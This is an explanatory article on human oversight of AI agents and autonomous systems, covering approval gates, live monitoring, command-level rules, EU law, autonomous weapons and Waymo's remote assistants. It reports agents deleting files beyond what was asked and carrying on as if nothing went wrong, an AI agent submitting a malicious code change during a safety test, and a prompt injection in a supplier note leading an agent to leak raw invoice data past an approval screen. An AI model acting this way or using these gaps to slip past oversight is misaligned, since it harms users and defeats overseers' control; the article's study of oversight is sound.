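# Human oversight of AI that is faster and knows more: approving, monitoring or commanding

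## What in-the-loop, on-the-loop and command-level oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which a person, the overseer, has the job of monitoring the system and intervening. By their definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. Legislators require oversight for risky uses of AI, and many people regard it as the last safeguard when technical ones fail.

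Organisations oversee AI in three main ways. Under in-the-loop oversight, the AI proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. Under on-the-loop oversight, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. Under command-level oversight, people set goals, limits and permissions, review results and can withdraw the system, but do not follow individual actions. All three depend on human attention, reaction time and knowledge, which stay roughly the same while AI systems get faster and more capable.

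### One task, three arrangements

Suppose a company's shared drive holds 40,000 files that nobody has opened for five years, and the office manager asks an agent to clear them out. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps, such as running commands or editing files.) Of the files, 300 are scanned contracts that the company must keep by law, stored in a folder called "Misc 2019".

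If the manager approves each deletion, she sees a file name, a date and perhaps a reason, and decides yes or no before anything is deleted. When she says no, there is nothing to undo, but a mistaken yes may be permanent. At ten seconds a file, the job takes her 111 hours, or about fourteen working days, and people who answer the same prompt thousands of times tend to stop reading it, which is called approval fatigue. Even while she is still paying attention, she can learn very little from a file name like "scan_0417.pdf".

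Under live monitoring, the agent deletes files while the manager watches a scrolling log with a pause button beside it. Her only decision is whether to stop the run. At twenty files a second, the whole job takes 33 minutes, but the contracts are deleted in fifteen seconds, so she has only that long to notice them, realise what they are and press the button. Whether she can recover anything depends on the company's backups, which are separate from the monitoring.

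In the command-level version, she writes the rules beforehand. The agent may delete only files untouched for five years, and it must leave the legal and finance folders alone, put everything in a holding area for thirty days, and ask her about any file whose owner it cannot identify. Passing an action to a person instead of letting it go ahead is called escalation. She does other work, and a week later she reads a summary and opens a random sample of 200 files. She can restore anything still in the holding area, and she can take away the agent's access. But her rule about legal folders does not cover "Misc 2019", and there is a 22 percent chance that her sample contains none of the 300 contracts.

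Few real systems use only one arrangement. The same agent might delete temporary files without asking, show a log of everything else, and request approval before it empties a shared folder. Gaube and colleagues expect several layers of oversight to run at once. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient (real-time oversight), a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many cases and retrains the model (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining (compliance oversight). Approval and live monitoring both belong to the real-time layer. Command-level oversight is closest to the systemic layer, except that the people in command also decide what the system may do.

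### Where the vocabulary comes from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where readings travel from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to its motors. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor to diagrams by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who worked on remote-controlled vehicles, and his colleagues. In these diagrams, a loop that could run without a human is extended to include one. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how an operator's control over such vehicles varies with the degree of automation, and it became known for its scale of levels. PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia of petroleum engineering, reproduces a revised version of the scale. At level 1, the human does the whole task apart from the machine's physical operation. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options.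 At level 5, it chooses an action and performs it if the human approves, which is in-the-loop oversight in the present sense. Higher levels require less and less from the human.

Sheridan called the wider arrangement supervisory control. The supervisor could monitor the machine, operate it directly or reprogram it. Monitoring and setting rules were therefore parts of one job, but later writers separated them.

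The sharpest definitions come from the debate over weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. The US Defense Department set out its own terms in a directive of November 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the department's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human supervisor. The department therefore classed a supervised weapon as autonomous, while Human Rights Watch's classification depended on how effective the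 supervision was.

In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI defined three terms in the chapter *Human Agency and Oversight* of its ethics guidelines. Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the guidelines describe as neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Read strictly, this is looser than prior approval, since a person may be able to intervene in every cycle of a system that never waits for approval. Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation, so an engineer who changes a model before release would count, though not under the weapons definition. Human-in-command, the broadest term, is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

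Some writers on human-AI collaboration have since used "human-in-command" in nearly the opposite sense, for a person who starts every operation and takes part in every step, as with a pocket calculator or a translation app. "Command-level" avoids the confusion. For "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop", the weapons usage is more practical than the European one, because anyone can check whether a machine waits for approval or continues until someone stops it.

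Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for systems that make or support decisions. Keeping a friend in the loop means informing him without expecting him to do anything, whereas a control loop exists so that somebody or something acts. "Human in the loop" can carry either meaning, so a vendor can use it to reassure customers without saying what the human does. They also point out that a system for assessing applications, for example, has no return path of the kind that Sheridan drew. The first objection seems right. The second applies less to agents, which act on a file system, read the result and act again, much as an undersea vehicle does. Wilson and colleagues propose asking instead who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

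### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent legal attempt to spell this out. It covers high-risk systems, a category that includes uses such as hiring and safety components of certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, current to 27 July 2026, obliges the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

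- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, against other available evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

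The article specifies one of the three arrangements, in-the-loop oversight, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

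None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing compliance. Most systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

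Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined a near-final version of the Act and found the list in Article 14 uneven. It includes a stop button, which an inspector can check for, and a proper understanding of the system's limitations, which is open to many interpretations. The article requires attention to the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need just as much. It also barely addresses whether the overseer wants to do the job. Article 26(2) does require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

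### The speed gap and the knowledge gap

Two gaps can keep a person from overseeing an AI system effectively. The speed gap is the difference between how fast the AI acts and how fast the person can review or react. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the AI can work out and what the person can check without help.

A trading program can have a large speed gap and almost no knowledge gap. Suppose it sells 100 shares whenever the price drops below the average of the past hour. A trainee with a calculator can check any single order, but if somebody types 10,000 instead of 100, the program may send many orders before the supervisor notices. A long mathematical proof written by an AI is the reverse case. The reader can spend a year on it and may still be unable to tell whether the step on page 90 holds.

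The two gaps need different remedies. A forced delay of a minute between orders would make the trading program easy to supervise. Delay would not help someone overseeing the proof, who needs more expertise or some aid to judgment. An organisation that mistakes one gap for the other may buy faster alarms for people who would not understand what the alarms were about.

The gaps in speed and knowledge interact. Sterz and colleagues observe that an overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand the situation, so speed can keep someone from working out an answer they would have known given ten minutes. In extreme cases, the overseer has only a split second to override the system and cannot physically press the button in time. A faster system also produces more to check, and nobody can do ten thousand checks in an afternoon, even if each one is easy.

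### When oversight still works

Oversight still works as the gap widens if the person can see the problem, understand it and act in time, and has the authority and motive to act. It fails if any one of these is missing, as could happen in several ways with the file-cleaning agent. The log might compress 300 deletions into one line, so the manager never sees the contracts. She might see them but not know the retention rule, or know the rule but need twenty seconds when she has only fifteen. Or the person at the screen might be a junior employee who isn't allowed to stop a job a director ordered, or whose bonus depends on freeing up storage.

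Sterz and colleagues arrive at similar conditions by a more philosophical route. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it. An overseer is effective, on their definition, if and only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that she can really change the system or its effects, and above all the risk in question;
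- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of her decision situation;
- self-control, the ability to decide for any path of action open to her and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit the role.

An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken or if her workplace routinely ignores her objections. On the same account, moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions together. A company can therefore give someone the title of overseer, and blame her when things go wrong, without giving her what she would need to be morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same outcome, an illusion of control in which people hold the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm.

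Seeing and understanding both fall under epistemic access, but they are separated here because they fail at different levels of oversight. Someone who approves actions one by one may see everything and understand little, while an expert reviewer at command level may never come across the bad case. Authority belongs to causal power, and motive to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues do not include time among their four conditions. They treat time pressure as a circumstance that weakens those conditions, which is reasonable for a theory meant to cover both university admissions and factory robots, but time should be listed separately when the overseen system keeps getting faster.

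The shorter test handles self-control least well. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, even with the screens, the training and the button. Under the shorter test, this counts as a failure to see, which is accurate but doesn't show that the job itself is the cause and that a better screen might not fix it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to how an organisation designs the overseer's work. A stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and a satisfying job makes the right intentions more likely, though no job design will stop someone who means harm.

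Neither version defines how much is enough in a way that an inspector could apply to every system. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that knowledge sufficient for overseeing a recommendation tool would be far too little for a machine that can injure someone.

They also look at one overseer and one situation, and an organisation can oversee each case adequately and still fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which discusses companies that use AI to do AI research, distinguishes oversight demand, which is how much oversight the work needs, from oversight capacity, which is the ability to provide it. Capacity includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The paper is ultimately concerned with the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A company with enough capacity may still skip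 checks to save money or time, or through negligence.

The speed gap raises the demand for oversight, because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour. The knowledge gap lowers humans' capacity to provide it, because results are harder to understand when, for instance, they use novel mathematics. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who no longer do the work themselves may gradually lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they would need to spot an error in it.

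Automation can also make oversight easier. AI systems leave logs and intermediate outputs that make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and agents can be monitored continuously, which few employees would accept. More capable systems may make fewer errors, which reduces the demand for oversight, and researchers who use AI for routine coding could spend the time saved on review. They could equally spend it building stronger systems, as Chan and colleagues note, and that could raise the demand again.

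## The case for approving each consequential action

In-the-loop oversight is the only one of the three arrangements in which a person looks at an act before it happens. Under live monitoring or later review, the agent has already acted by the time anyone objects. Rules written in advance can block an act, but only if somebody foresaw it, and nobody foresaw the contracts in "Misc 2019". The argument for approval is strongest when an act can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted contract from a backup, but it can't take back an email that sent the customer list to a competitor.

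Such losses are common among the cases that people report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 207 of them, the agent did real harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Among those cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40 percent were unrecoverable and another 29 percent took the user substantial effort to put right. Of the users whose awareness is known, 83 percent noticed the harm immediately, so noticing quickly was often not enough. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people seldom post about a file they restored in a minute.

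In July 2026 a human reviewer rejected a malicious code change that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). However, AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance.

### Why a person should decide to kill

Killing is the extreme case of an irreversible act, and the argument for requiring human approval of it is about more than preventing mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement.

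The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. The people who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. To meet these duties, a commander has to judge the particular situation, which can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders gains protection at that moment. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon.

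The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after somebody switches it on, selects and strikes targets by matching sensor readings to a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. To act lawfully, that person would have to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under tight limits on targets and surroundings.

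The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch such a weapon and remains accountable for it. But that person may not know enough to make the decision properly. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, such a commander has causal power without epistemic access.

A separate moral objection would remain even if sensors became very good. According to the ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a human may authorise the weapon's deployment, but no one bears the death in conscience at the moment it happens. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also objects on moral grounds to machines that take lives without human control and judgement.

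This objection is harder to assess. An artillery crew firing at a distant position may never learn whom it killed, yet few people think this makes artillery immoral. A defender could answer that the crew chose the place and time, but that answer again depends on what the person knew, as the legal argument does. If a machine killed fewer people wrongfully than soldiers do, somebody who values human decision only as a safeguard should prefer the machine. Somebody who thinks a person owes it to the victim to make the decision would still refuse, and would have to accept some additional deaths.

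The ICRC asks for less than its language about human judgement might suggest. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, with limits on duration, area and scale, no civilians present, and a supervisor who can step in. A human would therefore have to choose any target that is a person, but the ICRC accepts a mixture of on-the-loop and command-level oversight when the target is an incoming missile.

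Its legal paper also leaves out software that only recommends targets. An officer could approve such recommendations within seconds, exercising very little judgement, and still comply with the proposed ban.

### What governments have accepted

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United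 States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

The wording weakened during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account in Lex International's newsletter, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate", which became "elaborate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

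The states disagree less about the principle than about whether to make new law. In 2019 the convention's expert group affirmed that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully. But a government can accept that statement whether it takes human judgement to mean an officer approving each strike or one setting a search area hours earlier, so the agreement doesn't settle which arrangement to use.

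The principle is more specific for nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

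A launch decision suits prior approval unusually well. It is extremely rare, so approvers don't start approving requests out of habit, and if nobody answers, there is no launch. But human control over the launch is only a partial safeguard if the people deciding rely on an AI system to determine whether an attack is under way.

### How an approval gate works

In software, the equivalent of launch authority is an approval gate. When an agent proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, the program that carries out its actions, called the harness, first checks the proposal against rules that may allow it, deny it or require a person's decision. If a person must decide, the harness shows them a description of the action and waits. It then either performs the action and returns the result to the agent, or tells the agent that the person refused, in which case the agent may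 look for another way to do the same thing.

Designers require approval at different points. Zhong and colleagues compared six widely used coding tools and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask by default before their built-in tools change a file in the user's project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor do not.

The available answers also matter. "Yes, this once" keeps the person reviewing each action, but "Yes, and don't ask again" is a standing permission that lets later actions of that kind go ahead without review.

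The case for approval also depends on what happens when the approver doesn't respond. If the harness waits or treats silence as a refusal, the worst result is usually a stalled job. If it proceeds after sixty seconds, the arrangement is on-the-loop oversight with a time limit for objecting. Proceeding after a timeout can make sense where inaction is the greater danger, as with shutting down an overheating machine, but the designer gives up the main advantage of approval.

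Finally, the harness must perform exactly the action that the person approved. If the recipient of an email changes after the person approves it, the approval no longer applies.

### What a bare command leaves out

Many approval gates show little more than the command to be run. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns Rust source code into a working program. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a package the project relies on. The command then also runs that package's build script, which reads the user's private login key and changes their command-line settings. The approver sees only a harmless-looking command and approves it. An expert would probably approve it too, because the command looks the same when the build is safe.

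Sometimes the danger is visible but easy to miss. In one reported incident, an agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde). On many systems an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that instead.

Automatic filters have the same weakness when they inspect only the text of a command. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python program that deletes them. The agent's own account is not a reliable substitute either. In 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

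A person can also fully understand a command and still miss what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

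### Does a better prompt produce better decisions?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether approvers decide better when they can see that history. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined them to state the consequence: approval would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. That statement was linked to the supporting events, and volunteers had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the rule.

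Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on unsafe ones, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests refused (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in order of time | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
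| Assembled consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

With the short description, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from simply giving them the facts. The further gain from assembling those facts is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The study is therefore much better evidence for showing approvers the history than for any particular way of presenting it. The assembled statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

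Even the best group let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The conditions were easy in one respect, because half of all requests were unsafe and the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious throughout the twenty-minute session. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare. Professional reviewers might do better than unpaid volunteers, but the study can't show that.

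Rarity also changes what the refusals cost. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that the volunteers' error rates carried over, which is a generous assumption. Replacing the short description with the assembled consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That is a good bargain if each unsafe action leaks a customer database and a poor one if it misplaces a draft. (The difference in refusals, 10 against 17, is itself small enough to be partly chance.)

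Some system also has to assemble the statement. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and tracks which files derive from which. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. Any violation it misses never appears on the approver's screen, and a confident but wrong summary could encourage the automation bias that the screen is meant to reduce.

The monitor did well without a person, which is awkward for supporters of human approval. When it blocked suspicious actions by itself, one small agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52. The volunteers faced different cases, so their results are not directly comparable with the monitor's, but Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should handle clear violations and that people are most useful where the monitor lacks evidence.

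### Keeping gates few

Those who favour human approval generally concede that people cannot approve every action. If reading each request carefully takes 33 seconds, 200 approvals take an hour and fifty minutes. Zhong and colleagues observe that approval fatigue leads some users to switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs unchecked. The researchers would keep prompts for sensitive accesses and for a final review. Similarly, the ICRC says it does not seek to ban every autonomous weapon system, according to Al-Monitor.

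Fewer actions need approval in advance if more of them can be reversed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. YoloFS can't undo the leak of a secret that an agent has read and passed on, so access to secrets still needs approval in advance.

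The office manager could likewise require approval only for actions she can't undo. The AI could move 40,000 files to a holding area without asking, since she can move them back. It would need her approval to empty that area after thirty days, but she would make one decision instead of 40,000. The AI would have to tell her that the files include 300 signed contracts, because she would say yes if the prompt were only "Empty folder?"

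## The case for monitoring and stepping in

Most of an agent's actions need no human decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 percent of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At 33 seconds a request, a person would need more than nine hours to approve a thousand actions, but only about four and a half minutes to approve the eight irreversible ones.

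On-the-loop oversight is a way of handling the other 992. The person watching can usually reverse the damage, so if she notices a mistake a little late, she loses some work but not the whole file. If the exceptions are rare enough, she can monitor many machines at once.

The 0.8 percent figure is rough. Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. But the 0.8 percent would have to be many times higher before it made sense for people to approve every action.

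A person who follows a whole run can also see things that a request alone would not show, such as the copying of raw invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' example.

Some researchers go further and regard only the monitor as an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between a person in the loop, who is a necessary part of the process, and a person on the loop, who stands outside it and corrects it. On this view, an approver who routinely passes everything provides no oversight. That is fair, but the view is too harsh on other approvers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were exercising oversight in any ordinary sense when they refused most unsafe requests with the best screen.

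### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists have worked out how to calculate the number of machines one person can cover. In supervisory control, as Sheridan described it, a person gives a machine an instruction, lets it act on its own sensor readings for a while, then returns to correct it or give it the next instruction. In teleoperation, the person steers continuously and can't look away.

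How many machines one person can oversee depends on two lengths of time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long she can then expect to spend bringing it back to its best.

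Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. That share is the interaction time divided by the whole cycle of interaction and neglect. The number of robots she can manage, known as the fan-out, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

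If a robot needs one minute of an operator's attention and then runs acceptably for three minutes without it, she can attend to three similar robots in that time. She can therefore manage four robots in total (3/1 + 1, where the "+ 1" is the first robot).

This number is an upper limit, and it assumes identical robots that don't depend on one another. Crandall and colleagues also point out that a person who returns to a robot needs a moment to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime. Somebody must also choose what level of performance is acceptable. A stricter standard shortens the neglect time, so the same robots need more people.

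Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with people who raced for prize money to find targets in a maze using simulated robots. Each player had 18 robots, and the researchers counted how many were making progress at once. The average was 1.5 when the robots stopped at obstacles and 5.1 when they planned a way around nearby ones. With the planning robots, it rose to 9.1 in a less cluttered maze.

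Speed had the opposite effect. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so players couldn't keep even one robot going all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. As AI agents become both more capable and faster, the number one person can supervise could rise or fall, because capability lengthens the time until an agent needs help while speed shortens it.

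The experiments also showed that designers can easily overestimate neglect time. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The players didn't wait that long. They redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, or gave them short errands because they didn't trust them with long ones. Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots, because the player has to check on all of them, choose one and remember what it was doing.

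### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Driverless taxis are the best-known current example of one person covering many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant.

Waymo doesn't publish how long an assistant spends on a request. If it were 30 seconds, each car would need to run for about 21 minutes between requests under the formula (42 other cars at 30 seconds each). But not all the cars drive at once. If half were parked or charging, each assistant would cover about 21 cars, and ten minutes would be enough.

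The staffing is therefore weaker evidence of the cars' independence than it seems. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. At 30 seconds a request, assistants working without pause could answer one request for every three miles driven. Requests may be far rarer than that, since a company needs spare staff for busy periods and some of the 70 assistants deal with collisions and emergency services instead.

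When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, it sends a question to an available human assistant, who answers and then becomes available to other cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), assistants are "not passively monitoring" the cars, and their advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and may reject the advice. Waymo also says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers.

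Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies the same questions. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Average one-way signal delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and one company gave a worst case of 500. No federal standard limits these delays. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation.

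The missing intervention rates are a more serious problem than the signal delays the senator's office stresses, because without them nobody outside the companies can work out how long a car runs before it needs help. The office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but these assistants mostly give advice. (Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.) For advice, the seconds a person spends looking and answering matter more than the fraction of a second the signal spends travelling.

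### When the requests come together

The fan-out formula uses averages, and a supervisor who can cope with the average load may still be overwhelmed when many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, power failed across much of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike", a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

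If 1,000 cars asked for help at once, 70 assistants spending 30 seconds on each would take roughly seven minutes to reach the last one. In its account of a later hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The formula's assumption of independence also failed, because some cars were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS. An assistant might therefore have had to free particular cars first, and one who deals with each car separately may not see that.

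A company can prepare for such days by employing more assistants or taking cars off the road early, but both reduce the savings that made the arrangement attractive. The number of assistants it needs depends on its worst hour and on how much harm a stalled car does while it waits for help.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

Coding agents offer evidence of how much oversight people choose when the choice is theirs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default, but users can let it run without approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

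Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

Anthropic thinks people learn to let an agent work, watch it, and step in when something needs correcting, instead of approving each step. Some of its other data fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15 percent of the time when the user seemed expert at the task, compared with 4 percent for novices. Expertise does seem to help people rescue a job, but a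 job can succeed without being safe.

The higher interruption rate may instead mean that experienced users review less. New users who see every action beforehand can refuse it then and have little need to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. In the later study, an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and a novice's about 5. If experienced and new users differed in the same way, new users' rate of 5 percent of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' rate of 9 percent would mean one per 133, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task and number of sessions are different measures.

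Not every interruption catches a mistake. In about 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Both readings could be true, since the same person may have learned where to look and also look at less. Choosing between them would require knowing how many harmful actions went through without an interruption, which Anthropic's figures don't include. Anthropic notes that the default settings push beginners towards approval, that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test.

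Anthropic nevertheless argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but its claim about friction is hard to dispute when so many users turn approval off. Whether the rule would improve safety remains an open question. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks, so people were less involved where their own mistakes and the agent's would be harder to find.

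### Who has to notice the problem

The office manager watching a scrolling log and the human assistant at Waymo both oversee machines that act without prior approval. Only the manager is on the loop in the strict sense, because she has to notice trouble herself. The Waymo assistant relies on the car to request help, so the two arrangements can fail for quite different reasons.

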